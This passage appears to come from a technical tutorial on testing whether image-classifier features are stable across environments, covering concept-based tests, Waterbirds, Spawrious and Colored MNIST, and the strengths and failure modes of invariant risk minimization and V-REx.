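None of these remedies makes a feature stable if its effect on the label has changed. In the dataset by Slavutsky and Blei, 85%, 90% and 95% of red even digits have label 1 in the three training environments, so the label frequencies differ even among images with the same parity and color. A developer would need labeled images from the new environment to find out how color affects the label there.

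## Applying the test to photographs

Photographs, unlike colored digits, don't come with named features, so researchers must first identify candidate features to test. These features are also hard to separate from each other, and the environments usually differ in several ways at once.

### Finding and naming the candidates

A common approach uses a trained network's *representation* of each image, which is a long list of numbers the network computes. Some directions in the space of representations correspond to things people can name. To find the direction for "forest", researchers collect images with and without forests and fit a linear classifier that separates their representations. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the *concept activation vector* for "forest". A *concept bank* is a collection of such concepts with example images.

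The example images need checking. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers, dropped 27 of the 170 concepts in one concept bank because their images were mislabeled.

A direction may represent something other than its name, even when the labels are correct. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a standard classifier for each of 148 concepts. They then trained a second classifier to recognize images that lacked the concept but that the first had wrongly accepted. The second classifier was right 74% of the time on the original concept without having seen any examples of it, compared with 81% for the standard one and 50% for guessing. The standard direction for "car" seemed to respond partly to roads and vegetation. If the link between roads and the label changed, a stability test could reject "car" because of the roads.

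Choosing the example images carefully can reduce this overlap. The Waterbirds dataset shows birds pasted onto land or water. For the concept "land", *SwordBench* (2026) compares landbirds on land with landbirds on water. Both groups show the same class of bird, so the direction should capture the background.

Features also spread out inside a network. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) replaced the part of the representation at a visual cue's location with the matching part from a copy of the image without the cue. This reversed most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but not in later ones, where the cue's influence had already spread beyond its original location. Masking one region of a late layer therefore does not isolate a feature.

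Other tools suggest candidates automatically. *ConceptScope* (2025) extracts visual concepts from a dataset and sorts them into target, context and bias concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people or a language model flag concepts that are not physical attributes of the object. These judgments don't use environments, so they can serve as a separate check on a stability test.

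### Discover and Cure

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, look for named concepts whose contribution to a classifier varies between environments:

1. Build a bank of 224 concepts, such as "bed", "stripes" and "greenness", with 200 images of each from an image generator.
2. Train a network in the ordinary way. Sort the images of each class into two or three clusters, using the network's representations and predictions. Combine one cluster from each class to form an environment.
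3. For each environment, calculate the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer. This shows how the images there would change those weights.
4. Multiply the gradient by the concept's direction, which gives the concept's contribution to each class. Take the class with the largest total and calculate the variance of its contributions across environments.

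If v is the concept's direction and M₁ to M_k are the gradients for that class, the score is:

S = Var(v · M₁, …, v · M_k)

A high score is evidence that the concept is spurious. The method then blends images of high-scoring concepts into training photographs of other classes, so that each concept no longer indicates one class. It recalculates the scores as training continues.

This differs from comparing accuracies in two ways. The score describes what the current network would learn next, so it depends on when during training researchers measure it. The variance also grows with the size of the contribution. A concept that contributes 10 in one environment and 12 in another has a variance of 1, while one that contributes 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.25. The first concept is steadier in relative terms, but its score is four times as high.

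Like environments based on a classifier's mistakes, these clusters are useful only if the network has learned the spurious feature. The clusters matched the true groups well on MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs with different objects, but only partly on Waterbirds.

Wu and colleagues also blended in randomly chosen concepts, which shows how much the scores contributed. The table gives accuracy on the group of images where the classifier did worst. For ISIC, a set of skin photographs, it instead gives the probability that the classifier ranks a random melanoma above a random benign lesion, which would be 50% with guessing.

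| Dataset | Ordinary training | Random concepts | Concepts chosen by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 64.5% | 72.6% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 85.9% | 88.7% |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 32.3% | 32.1% | 36.1% |
| ISIC | 36.4% | 49.3% | 55.1% |

On MetaShift, most of the improvement came from the scores. On Waterbirds, random concepts produced nearly all of the improvement, partly because the researchers gave extra weight to rare combinations of bird and background.

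Better accuracy doesn't confirm that the method flagged the right concepts. A check independent of the method used ISIC, where annotators had marked seven artifacts such as rulers and ink. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each artifact was associated with the label, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rulers scored 0.411, ink 0.215 and gel bubbles 0.184. The three concepts with the highest instability scores were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which the researchers matched to the artifacts by resemblance, for example "stripes" to rulers.

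This evidence is encouraging but weak. The bank for ISIC contained only colors and textures, so the method could not have flagged "ruler" by name. The association also shows only that an artifact predicts the label, not that its link to the label changes between environments.

The Waterbirds bank had a similar gap. It covered colors, textures and natural scenery but not "bird" or "beak", so the experiment couldn't show whether the method would wrongly flag a causal feature.

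The concept names are approximate, so a flagged name is best read as a hint about a group of related features. For cats in MetaShift, the top three concepts were "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain". When the researchers removed "bed" and "sofa" from the concept bank, the top three became "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley", and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

Inserting the artifact into new images is a more direct check. *S²COPE* (2026) generated concepts for ISIC, such as "green circular patch", without using any artifact labels. The researchers then added a colored patch to photographs of malignant lesions that the classifier had labeled correctly. The classifier got 74.9% of them wrong, which is strong evidence that it relied on patches. After the researchers filtered out training images with patches and retrained the last step of the classifier, it still got 59.9% wrong, which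 shows that filtering removed only part of that reliance.

### Scoring segments for necessity and sufficiency

Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, don't name the features. They divide a representation into segments and test what happens to a classifier's answers when they replace some of the segments:

1. Train an encoder that turns each image into several segments, or take the representation from an existing network. Train a classifier on all the segments together.
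2. Keep one segment of an image and replace the others with segments drawn at random from the training environments. The error rate measures *sufficiency*, and a low rate means the segment is enough by itself.
3. Replace that segment and keep the others. The share of answers that are still correct measures *necessity*, and a low share means the classifier needs the segment.
4. Repeat this in every training environment and combine the worst results.
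5. Keep the segments with the best scores and train a new classifier on them.

The combined score is:

score = −(highest error rate in step 2) − (highest share correct in step 3)

Suppose a segment has error rates of 10% and 30% in two environments, and replacing the segment leaves 20% and 25% of answers correct. Its score is −0.30 − 0.25 = −0.55. An optional third term rewards segments whose replacement leaves the classifier's answer unchanged, which counteracts the necessity part.

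Cheng and Li adopted this approach because a feature can be stable without being useful for prediction. But the scores depend on a classifier that may rely on a spurious feature. This would happen in the two training environments of Colored MNIST, for example, if shape and color were the two segments and the classifier had learned to always predict from color.

| Segment | Highest error when kept alone | Highest share correct when replaced | Score |
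|---|---|---|---|
| Color | 20% | 50% | −0.70 |
| Shape | 50% | 90% | −1.40 |

Color gets the better score, so the method would keep it and drop shape. Cheng and Li also define a stricter measure, the share of images for which the classifier is right at first, wrong once the segment is replaced, and right when only the segment is kept. That measure would be 40–45% for color and zero for shape. They prove that causal segments score higher than spurious ones, but only by assuming that causal features determine the label without noise, which isn't true of Colored MNIST.

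The paper's own digit experiment has no feature like color. It uses eight versions of MNIST that change the appearance of the digits but not their labels. The training environments contained clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast digits, and the test environments contained rotated, inverted, thickened and thinned digits. Classifiers using the best three segments averaged 87.4% accuracy on the test environments, compared with 57.9% for ordinary training and 72.2% for invariant risk minimization. (The four accuracies listed for the best three segments average 87.9%.) Most of the gain over ordinary training came from inverted digits, where accuracy rose from 9.8% to 85.4%.

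Another experiment used PACS, a collection of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. When trained on two styles and tested on the other two, the method averaged 91.4% accuracy over the six possible splits, compared with 83.5% for ordinary training.

Accuracy on unseen environments was the only independent check. Neither dataset records which segments are causal, so the experiments can't show whether the method ranked them correctly. The results also don't include a comparison with a classifier trained on randomly chosen segments, which was very informative for *Discover and Cure*.

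### Coyotes and raccoons on three cameras

*Scene*, a demonstration by the research group Fast Forward Labs, used photographs from wildlife cameras as its environments. The group trained two networks on photographs from two cameras to tell coyotes from raccoons, then tested them on photographs from a third. One network had ordinary training and the other used invariant risk minimization (see "Training a network to find the stable feature").

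| Camera | Photographs | Coyotes | Raccoons | Share of coyotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training camera | 858 | 582 | 276 | 68% |
| Second training camera | 753 | 512 | 241 | 68% |
| Test camera | 522 | 144 | 378 | 28% |

The two networks were about equally accurate on the training photographs. On the test camera, invariance training scored 79% and ordinary training 36%.

Each camera photographs one fixed scene, and coyotes make up 68% of the photographs from each of the two training cameras, so knowing which camera took a picture doesn't help predict the animal. This is evidence against the usual explanation, that the ordinary network relied on the background. A misleading clue would have to vary within a camera's photographs, as the time of day does.

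The change in class balance is another possible explanation. A network that predicted "coyote" whenever its confidence was low would do well on the training cameras and badly on the test camera. Always predicting "raccoon" would score 72% on the test camera, only about 7 points less than invariance training. Separate accuracies for coyotes and raccoons would help distinguish the two explanations.

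If the 522 test photographs were independent, the 95% interval around 79% would extend about 3.5 points either way. The interval would be wider if several photographs showed the same animal. More importantly, testing on one camera doesn't measure how much the results vary between cameras, so the 43-point gap might be much smaller, or reversed, on a fourth camera.

Fast Forward Labs also tried to see which parts of each photograph the networks used by hiding patches and recording how the predictions changed. In some photographs, the invariance-trained network relied more on the animal's body, but the group found no consistent pattern across all 2,133.

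A larger study could use the same kind of data. According to *DataS^3* (2025), the 2020 version of the iWildCam collection has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras, and both the backgrounds and the frequency of each species vary between locations. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) reports that the iWildCam challenges never use the same camera for training and testing. Researchers could therefore report how much results vary across many unseen cameras.

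### Waterbirds

Anyone can test the background in Waterbirds by counting. The numbers of images that Wu and colleagues list give these results:

| Images | Background matches the bird | Waterbirds among water backgrounds | Waterbirds among land backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set (4,795) | 95% | 85% | 2% |
| Test set (5,794) | 50% | 22% | 22% |

The background's accuracy as a predictor falls by 45 points, so it fails the test. Landbirds make up 77–78% of both sets, so a change in class balance can't explain the drop.

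Most published results on Waterbirds instead measure how well a trained classifier classifies the rarest combinations of bird and background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, compared methods with and without the 240 training images in which bird and background don't match. Without them, worst-group accuracy fell from 74.9% to 33.4% for ordinary training and from 90.7% to 15.1% for last-layer retraining. Their own method, which creates the missing combinations by pasting cut-out birds onto other backgrounds, scored about 92% without the 240 images. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also reports more than 90% when bird and background always match in training.

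Results from different papers are hard to compare. The same type of network, trained in the ordinary way, scored 63.7% in Wu and colleagues' experiments and 74.9% in Roder and Schweighofer's. The choice of images also affects accuracy, even when the mix of birds and backgrounds is fixed. In *Mind the Tail* (2026), worst-group accuracy was 64.0% after training on easy examples and 52.2% after training on difficult ones, with the same number of images from each combination.

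A 2025 experiment by Li and Xie shows why environments need to be described precisely. They treated each combination of bird and background as an environment. They describe the test images as landbirds on water in one place and as images with land backgrounds in another. If the first description is right, always answering "landbird" would score 100%. Ordinary training scored 54.8%, invariant risk minimization 48.8% and their own method 64.8%. They write that their method consistently did best, but CausIRL, another method in the same table, scored 68.6%.

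### Spawrious

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, used an image generator to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. The benchmark has two kinds of task, each with three levels of difficulty.

In the one-to-one tasks, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining pictures of every breed have the same background. In the test environment, each breed appears on backgrounds that are new to it, mostly ones that belonged to other breeds in training.

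In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two breeds share another pair. The test environment swaps the pairs. In the hardest version, bulldogs and dachshunds are always on a beach in the first training environment and in snow in the second. Labradors and corgis are always on a mountain in the first and in a desert in the second.

The recipe is enough to calculate the accuracy of a background-only rule fitted on the pooled training data. The last column gives the test accuracy that Lynch and colleagues measured for a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained in the ordinary way.

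| Task | Background rule, first training environment | Background rule, second training environment | Background rule, test | Ordinary network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, hard | 98% | 90% | 0% | 71.3% |
| Many-to-many, hard | 50% | 50% | 0% | 58.7% |

The stability test works on the one-to-one task, where the background's accuracy changes by about 8 points between the training environments. On the many-to-many task, the test wrongly identifies the background as causal. A beach or snow narrows the answer to two breeds, so the background rule is right half the time in both training environments, twice as often as always guessing the same breed. No background appears in both environments, so researchers can't check whether a given background indicates the same breeds across environments. They would need a third environment that showed, for example, a labrador in the snow.

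Every method that Lynch and colleagues tried scored 98–99% on new images from the training environments, but none reached 70% on the hardest many-to-many task. In *Order Matters* (2026), ordinary training scored 43.0% on that task and the best method 53.0%. The choice of pretrained network can make a larger difference than the training method. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports 81% on Spawrious with DINO-v2 and 37% with MoCo-v3.

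### What to record

Other people can check a verdict on photographs only if they can reconstruct the comparison. A practitioner should record:

- where the labels came from, which images belong to each environment, and how many have each label
- every candidate feature considered, including those that passed, with the example images that define it
- how the single-feature classifier isolated each candidate, and the result of any check for leaks
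- the margin set in advance, and the accuracy of the same fixed rule in each environment, both overall and for each label, next to the accuracy of a constant guess
- the number of independent units, such as cameras or patients, and the spread between training runs
- which feature values appear in more than one environment, since a background seen in only one can't be compared
- at least one check that doesn't use the stability score, with a control.

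*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) includes a control of this kind. The researchers remove the background concepts from a Waterbirds classifier and measure its accuracy on the rare combinations of bird and background. They then do the same with the bird concepts. If the concepts have the right names, removing the bird concepts should lower that accuracy, while removing the background concepts should not.

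## Training a network to find the stable feature

Every test so far has started from a candidate feature that a person named, such as color or shape. Developers can instead train a network to find stable features. They keep the environments separate during training and add a penalty that grows when the network's predictions fit the label differently across environments. The candidate is whatever feature the network computes from the image, and training adjusts it until the penalty is small.

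### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues divide the network into a representation Φ, which turns the image into numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for the lowest total loss, but it accepts a representation only if a single classifier is the best one for it in every environment:

minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimize R_e(w ∘ Φ) separately in each environment e

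R_e is the average loss in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ first and then w. With squared or logarithmic loss, the best classifier predicts the average label for each value of the representation, so for a label of 0 or 1, the condition is the same as invariance. A representation that contains only color doesn't meet this condition in Colored MNIST, because 80% of red digits have label 1 in one training environment and 90% do in the other.

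This problem is hard to solve directly, since every change to Φ means finding the best classifier again in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and reduces the classifier to a multiplier w, fixed at 1:

minimize Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ × (slope of R_e(w × Φ) at w = 1)²]

The slope is zero if making all the predictions slightly larger or slightly smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

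The slope penalty has no sudden jump near the stable solution, so it works better in training than a more obvious penalty, the distance between the fixed classifier and the best classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show why that distance jumps. When the representation contains only a trace of the spurious feature, the best classifier multiplies that trace by a huge number to compensate, which moves it far from the fixed classifier.

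### Penalizing differences in loss

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* takes a more direct route. Its main method, V-REx, penalizes the variance of the loss across environments:

minimize β × Var(R₁, …, R_m) + Σ R_e

Here m is the number of environments and β is the penalty weight. This objective applies the stability test during training, with loss in place of accuracy.

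The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows how both penalties work. The bits and labels are each −1 or 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and label. The best color-only predictor fitted to the pooled training data outputs 0.7 for red and −0.7 for green, and the best shape-only predictor outputs 0.5 or −0.5.

| Predictor | Loss at flip rate 0.2 | Loss at flip rate 0.1 | IRMv1 penalty, before λ | V-REx penalty, before β |
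|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 0.325 | 0.185 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 |
| Shape only | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |

The color predictor is too confident in one environment, where the best confidence would be 0.6, and not confident enough in the other, where it would be 0.8. Its slopes are 0.07 and −0.07. Its total loss is still 0.24 lower than the shape predictor's, so the shape predictor does better only when λ exceeds about 24 or β exceeds about 49. In practice the weights have to be larger, because predictors that mix color and shape do better than either one at moderate weights.

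The word "extrapolation" refers to a related method in the same paper that minimizes the worst loss over weighted combinations of the environments and allows negative weights. Giving the environment with a flip rate of 0.2 a weight of 8 and the other a weight of −7 imitates an environment with the colors reversed, where the flip rate is 0.9 (8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1). The color predictor's loss becomes 8 × 0.325 − 7 × 0.185 = 1.305, the same as it would be in that environment. The shape predictor's loss stays at 0.375.

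### The 2019 result

In the original experiment, the network trained with IRM scored far above the 17.1% that ordinary training reached on the reversed colors, and not far below the grayscale network's 73.0%. The risk extrapolation methods later did about as well with the same settings.

| Training method | Training environments | Reversed colors |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
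| Worst case, negative weights allowed | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| Worst case, positive weights only | 88.9% | 22.3% |

The bottom row shows that minimizing the loss in the worst training environment is not enough to make a network rely on shape. Color predicts the label better than shape in both environments, so a network can lower its worst loss by using color.

However, these scores came from settings chosen with the help of the test environment. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original team tried random settings for IRM and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the one with reversed colors. A network that relies on color scores about 10% there, so this rule excludes it. The experiment shows that IRM can find shape under some settings, but not that a developer with only the two training environments would have found those settings.

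Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings from the same ranges, using squared loss. IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training environments, with λ at a million, did notably worse on the reversed colors than a constant prediction of zero. A plausible reason is that a network can memorize the label of every training image, including the flipped ones. Its loss is then zero in every environment, so its penalty is zero too.

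### Choosing settings from the training environments

The most common way to choose settings is to measure accuracy on new images from the training environments. In Colored MNIST, this favors settings that make the network rely on color. Holding out one whole training environment wouldn't help, because color predicts the label better than shape does in both environments.

DomainBed, the benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built for comparing such methods, shows the effect. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports these accuracies with settings chosen on the training environments:

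| Dataset | Ordinary training | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| Office-Home (objects in four styles) | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

The 52% scores in the Colored MNIST row are averages over three experiments, each leaving out a different environment, rather than scores on the reversed colors alone. Ordinary training scored about 73% in two of the experiments and 10% on the reversed colors. The average for IRM makes it unlikely that IRM succeeded on the reversed colors, because a score of 60% there would require its other two scores to average under 48%.

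V-REx's performance also depends heavily on its settings. Its developers made versions of Colored MNIST in which the training environments also differed in their mix of labels, digits or shades of color, and tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of difference. At some of the largest differences, IRM never beat 50% accuracy on the test environment, and V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the trials.

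Results from 2026 are more favorable to IRM, but they have the same weakness. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested IRM on text by keeping a pretrained language model fixed and training only a linear classifier on its output. In one experiment, they inserted a neutral word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each book review. The word agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. The classifier got 11.7% of the test labels right with ordinary training and 67.2% with IRM.

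They ran nine such experiments, covering three datasets and three ways of linking the clue to the label, which correspond to the original, confounded and selection variants of Colored MNIST. IRM was more accurate than ordinary training on the test data in all nine, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On new texts from the training environments, ordinary training was more accurate in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. A developer who chose between the methods by their accuracy on those new texts would have picked ordinary training every time.

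Grunenwald and colleagues instead chose λ by its accuracy on the test distribution. They tried four values in 48 combinations of conditions and picked 100, which was the best or close to the best in 31 of them. They write that every value of λ beat ordinary training in this search, but in their table ordinary training is ahead in all 12 combinations with a confounder. The table is hard to reconcile with their main results, where IRM beat ordinary training by 6.9 to 45.5 points under confounding.

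A value of λ that works for one spurious feature may not suit another. When the spurious feature was an actor's name inserted into film reviews, ordinary training scored 73.9% overall on the test reviews, while IRM scored 74.5% with λ at 10 and 70.4% with λ at 100. The larger value did reduce the influence of the names. Inserting a misleading name lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 57.4% for ordinary training, but only from 71.6% to 67.1% for IRM. To decide which network is better, a developer would need to know how often misleading names will occur.

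Setting λ as high as possible isn't a safe default either. In the two-bit example with slightly unequal label noise, from the discussion of sampling error, IRMv1 behaves well at moderate values of λ but abruptly switches to a constant prediction at higher ones. Choosing the best-calibrated network, as Wald and colleagues did, avoids using the test environment, but it requires a minimum accuracy threshold that nobody would know in advance.

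### How the linear version can rely more on color

IRMv1 can choose the wrong predictor even with unlimited data and perfect training. It only checks whether a different multiplier would help, so Arjovsky and colleagues asked whether some predictors might pass this check without being invariant. Kamath and colleagues later found such predictors in the two-bit environments with 10% label noise.

The color flip rates there are 0.2 and 0.25 in training and 0.9 in the test. The table gives the size of each prediction when shape and color agree and when they conflict. In every case, the predicted label is the one that shape indicates.

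| Training method | Prediction if bits agree | Prediction if bits conflict | Loss at 0.2 | Loss at 0.25 | Loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM (shape only) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The 0.28 is the published figure; the predictor itself gives 0.30. Changing the color moves the ordinary predictor's output by 0.49 and the linear version's by 0.66. So the method designed to remove color relies on it more than ordinary training does, and its reliance grows as λ increases. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because it stays at 90% throughout, as in the earlier example.

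A short calculation shows why the constraint allows this. Write the prediction as w₁ × shape + w₂ × color. Let a be 1 minus twice the label noise, which is 0.8 here, and let b be 1 minus twice the color flip rate. The slope is zero in an environment when:

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for the other leaves:

w₂(2w₁a − 1) = 0

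One way to satisfy the constraint is to set w₂ to zero, which gives the shape-only predictor or a constant zero. The other is to set w₁ to 1/(2a). Putting that value back into the equation gives w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²), so w₁ is 0.625 and w₂ is about 0.33 or −0.33. This second solution doesn't depend on the flip rate, so it satisfies the constraint in every environment, including the test environment, and adding more training environments can't rule it out.

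Errors of opposite kinds cancel, so the constraint does not detect them. The next table compares the linear version's predictions with the actual average label, where a label counts as positive when it matches the shape.

| Color flip rate | Bits agree: predicted / actual | Bits conflict: predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.29 / 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.96 / 0.93 | 0.29 / 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.29 / 0.98 |

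In each environment, the predictor is too confident when the bits agree and not confident enough when they conflict. Multiplying every prediction by the same number would lower the loss on one group and raise it equally on the other, so the slope is zero. Full IRM would reject this predictor because it also lets the classifier change the two kinds of prediction separately. The linear version chooses the solution with the lowest training loss among those that pass, and this predictor has a lower loss than one based on shape whenever the average color flip rate in training is below about 0.29.

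The extra solutions exist only if a² is greater than 1/2, which means label noise is below about 14.6% or above about 85.4%. The original Colored MNIST has 25% label noise, so the problem could not have appeared there. Léon Bottou, who co-wrote the original IRM paper, gave this derivation to Kamath and colleagues. With logarithmic loss, the failure appears when label noise is below about 7.7%.

V-REx would reject the linear version's predictor because its loss differs between training environments. In this family, the loss stays the same at every flip rate only if w₂ is zero or w₁ is 1/a. Setting w₁ to 1/a gives a loss of at least 0.28, so a strict version of V-REx would choose shape, which has a loss of 0.18. But if label noise differs between environments, requiring equal losses can favor the spurious feature, as described earlier for comparisons of loss.

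Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, attribute the failure to IRM comparing each environment with a common standard rather than with the other environments. In the linear version, that standard itself varies with the environment. They propose requiring the average of prediction × label to be the same in every environment. In the two-bit model this average is w₁a + w₂b, so requiring it to match across two environments with different flip rates forces w₂ to zero.

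Their approach assumes that labels occur in the same proportions in every environment. The full condition behind it also requires the average prediction for each label to stay the same across environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that matching features within each label would solve Colored MNIST but would fail if the mix of digits changed.

In trained networks, the failure is milder than the theory predicts. On colored digits with 10% label noise, Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. Ordinary training's advantage became clearer when they gave the network color and handwriting through separate inputs, and clearest when they also swapped the two features' roles, making color the stable one.

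### Limits when environments are few or barely overlap

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that, for linear problems, IRM can recover the best invariant predictor if there are enough environments but can fail if there are too few. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes that its own methods can also fail with too few environments.

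"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" also constructs a nonlinear predictor that nearly matches the invariant one on the training environments, and so nearly satisfies the IRMv1 objective, but does no better than an ordinarily trained predictor in environments far from them. A network could, for example, use shape for images that resemble the training images and color for all others. No penalty computed on the training images would distinguish this network from one that always uses shape.

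People disagree about how much this matters in practice. Rosenfeld and colleagues concluded that IRM and its alternatives don't fundamentally improve on ordinary training in the nonlinear setting. The risk extrapolation paper argues in response that the theorem only shows that a bad solution exists. Every large network also has settings that fit the training data perfectly and fail on new data, yet training often avoids them. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap. In Colored MNIST, red and green versions of every digit appear in every environment, so the theorem has little bearing on that dataset.

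### When the stable part is too slow to find

Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe problems in which the data contain enough information to identify the stable feature, but no method can find it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This result depends on the assumption that another search problem is hard.

In that other problem, each example has many measurements, and the label depends on one hidden combination of a few of them. Trying every combination would reveal it, and Zhou and colleagues assume that nothing much faster works. Their motivation is the planted clique problem, in which someone links pairs of points at random, secretly picks a small group, and links all of its members to each other. Computer scientists know of no fast way to find the group when it is much smaller than the square root of the number of points. Zhou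 and colleagues don't claim that their assumption follows from the difficulty of that problem.

They turn the search problem into one with several environments as follows:

1. Draw separate examples of the measurements and labels for each environment.
2. Add one spurious measurement, equal to the label times a strength that differs between environments, plus noise.
3. Ask for the combination of measurements that is both stable and predictive.

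Exhaustive search can find the stable feature with a manageable number of examples, and two environments are enough. But if the original search problem has no fast solution, no fast method can even come close to the right answer, because such a method would also solve the original problem.

The difficulty is in finding the predictive combination among a great many useless ones, and it would exist even with a single environment. The spurious measurement is easy to detect by comparing correlations across environments, because its link to the label changes. The theorem therefore doesn't show that telling stable features from unstable ones is hard once those features have been specified.

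Zhou and colleagues also ran simulations with 20 measurements, four of them stable. The best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy. Exhaustive search has to check only 4,845 sets of four when there are 20 measurements, but about 41 billion when there are 1,000.

They place Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds among the easier cases, because a few spurious features there have correlations with the label that change a lot. Their own version of Colored MNIST fits this description. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0%, ordinary training 69.0% and a grayscale network 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%, so most of the gap closed with more data. (The grayscale scores exceed 75%, so these labels must be less noisy than the original ones.)

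### What a trained network says about the test

The output of a trained network is a feature of the image, so researchers can run the test on it. Arjovsky and colleagues did this by plotting how often images with a given output had label 1 in each environment. The curves for the IRM network were closer together than those for the ordinary network, but they separated at extreme outputs, where there were few images.

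The network's 66.9% accuracy on reversed colors shows that the two training environments contained enough information for it to favor shape over color. A network that read every digit correctly would need to follow shape on about 88% of the images where shape and color conflict to reach that score. The search for settings used the test environment, but the training did not.

A failure is harder to interpret, because it can come from the training or from the environments. The DomainBed networks failed on the same colored digits, where a simple count of colors and labels detects the change in color's accuracy with about 200 images per environment. The environments were good enough for the test, so the failure must come from the training objective or the choice of settings. If color's flip rate had been the same in every environment, the count would have failed too, and only new environments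 would have helped. Testing a few named features first can distinguish the two situations.

A network can also fail because it is too simple to use the cause. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which Y equals X², and X is as often negative as positive. X is the only cause of Y, but the best linear rule multiplies X by zero. A developer who saw only this result might conclude that X is useless.

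Successful training doesn't show that the network found a cause either. Suppose the images carry the annotation mark from the earlier example, which matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. A predictor that uses only the mark has a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.375 for one that uses only shape, and its IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are both zero, so training with either method would favor the mark over the digit's shape.
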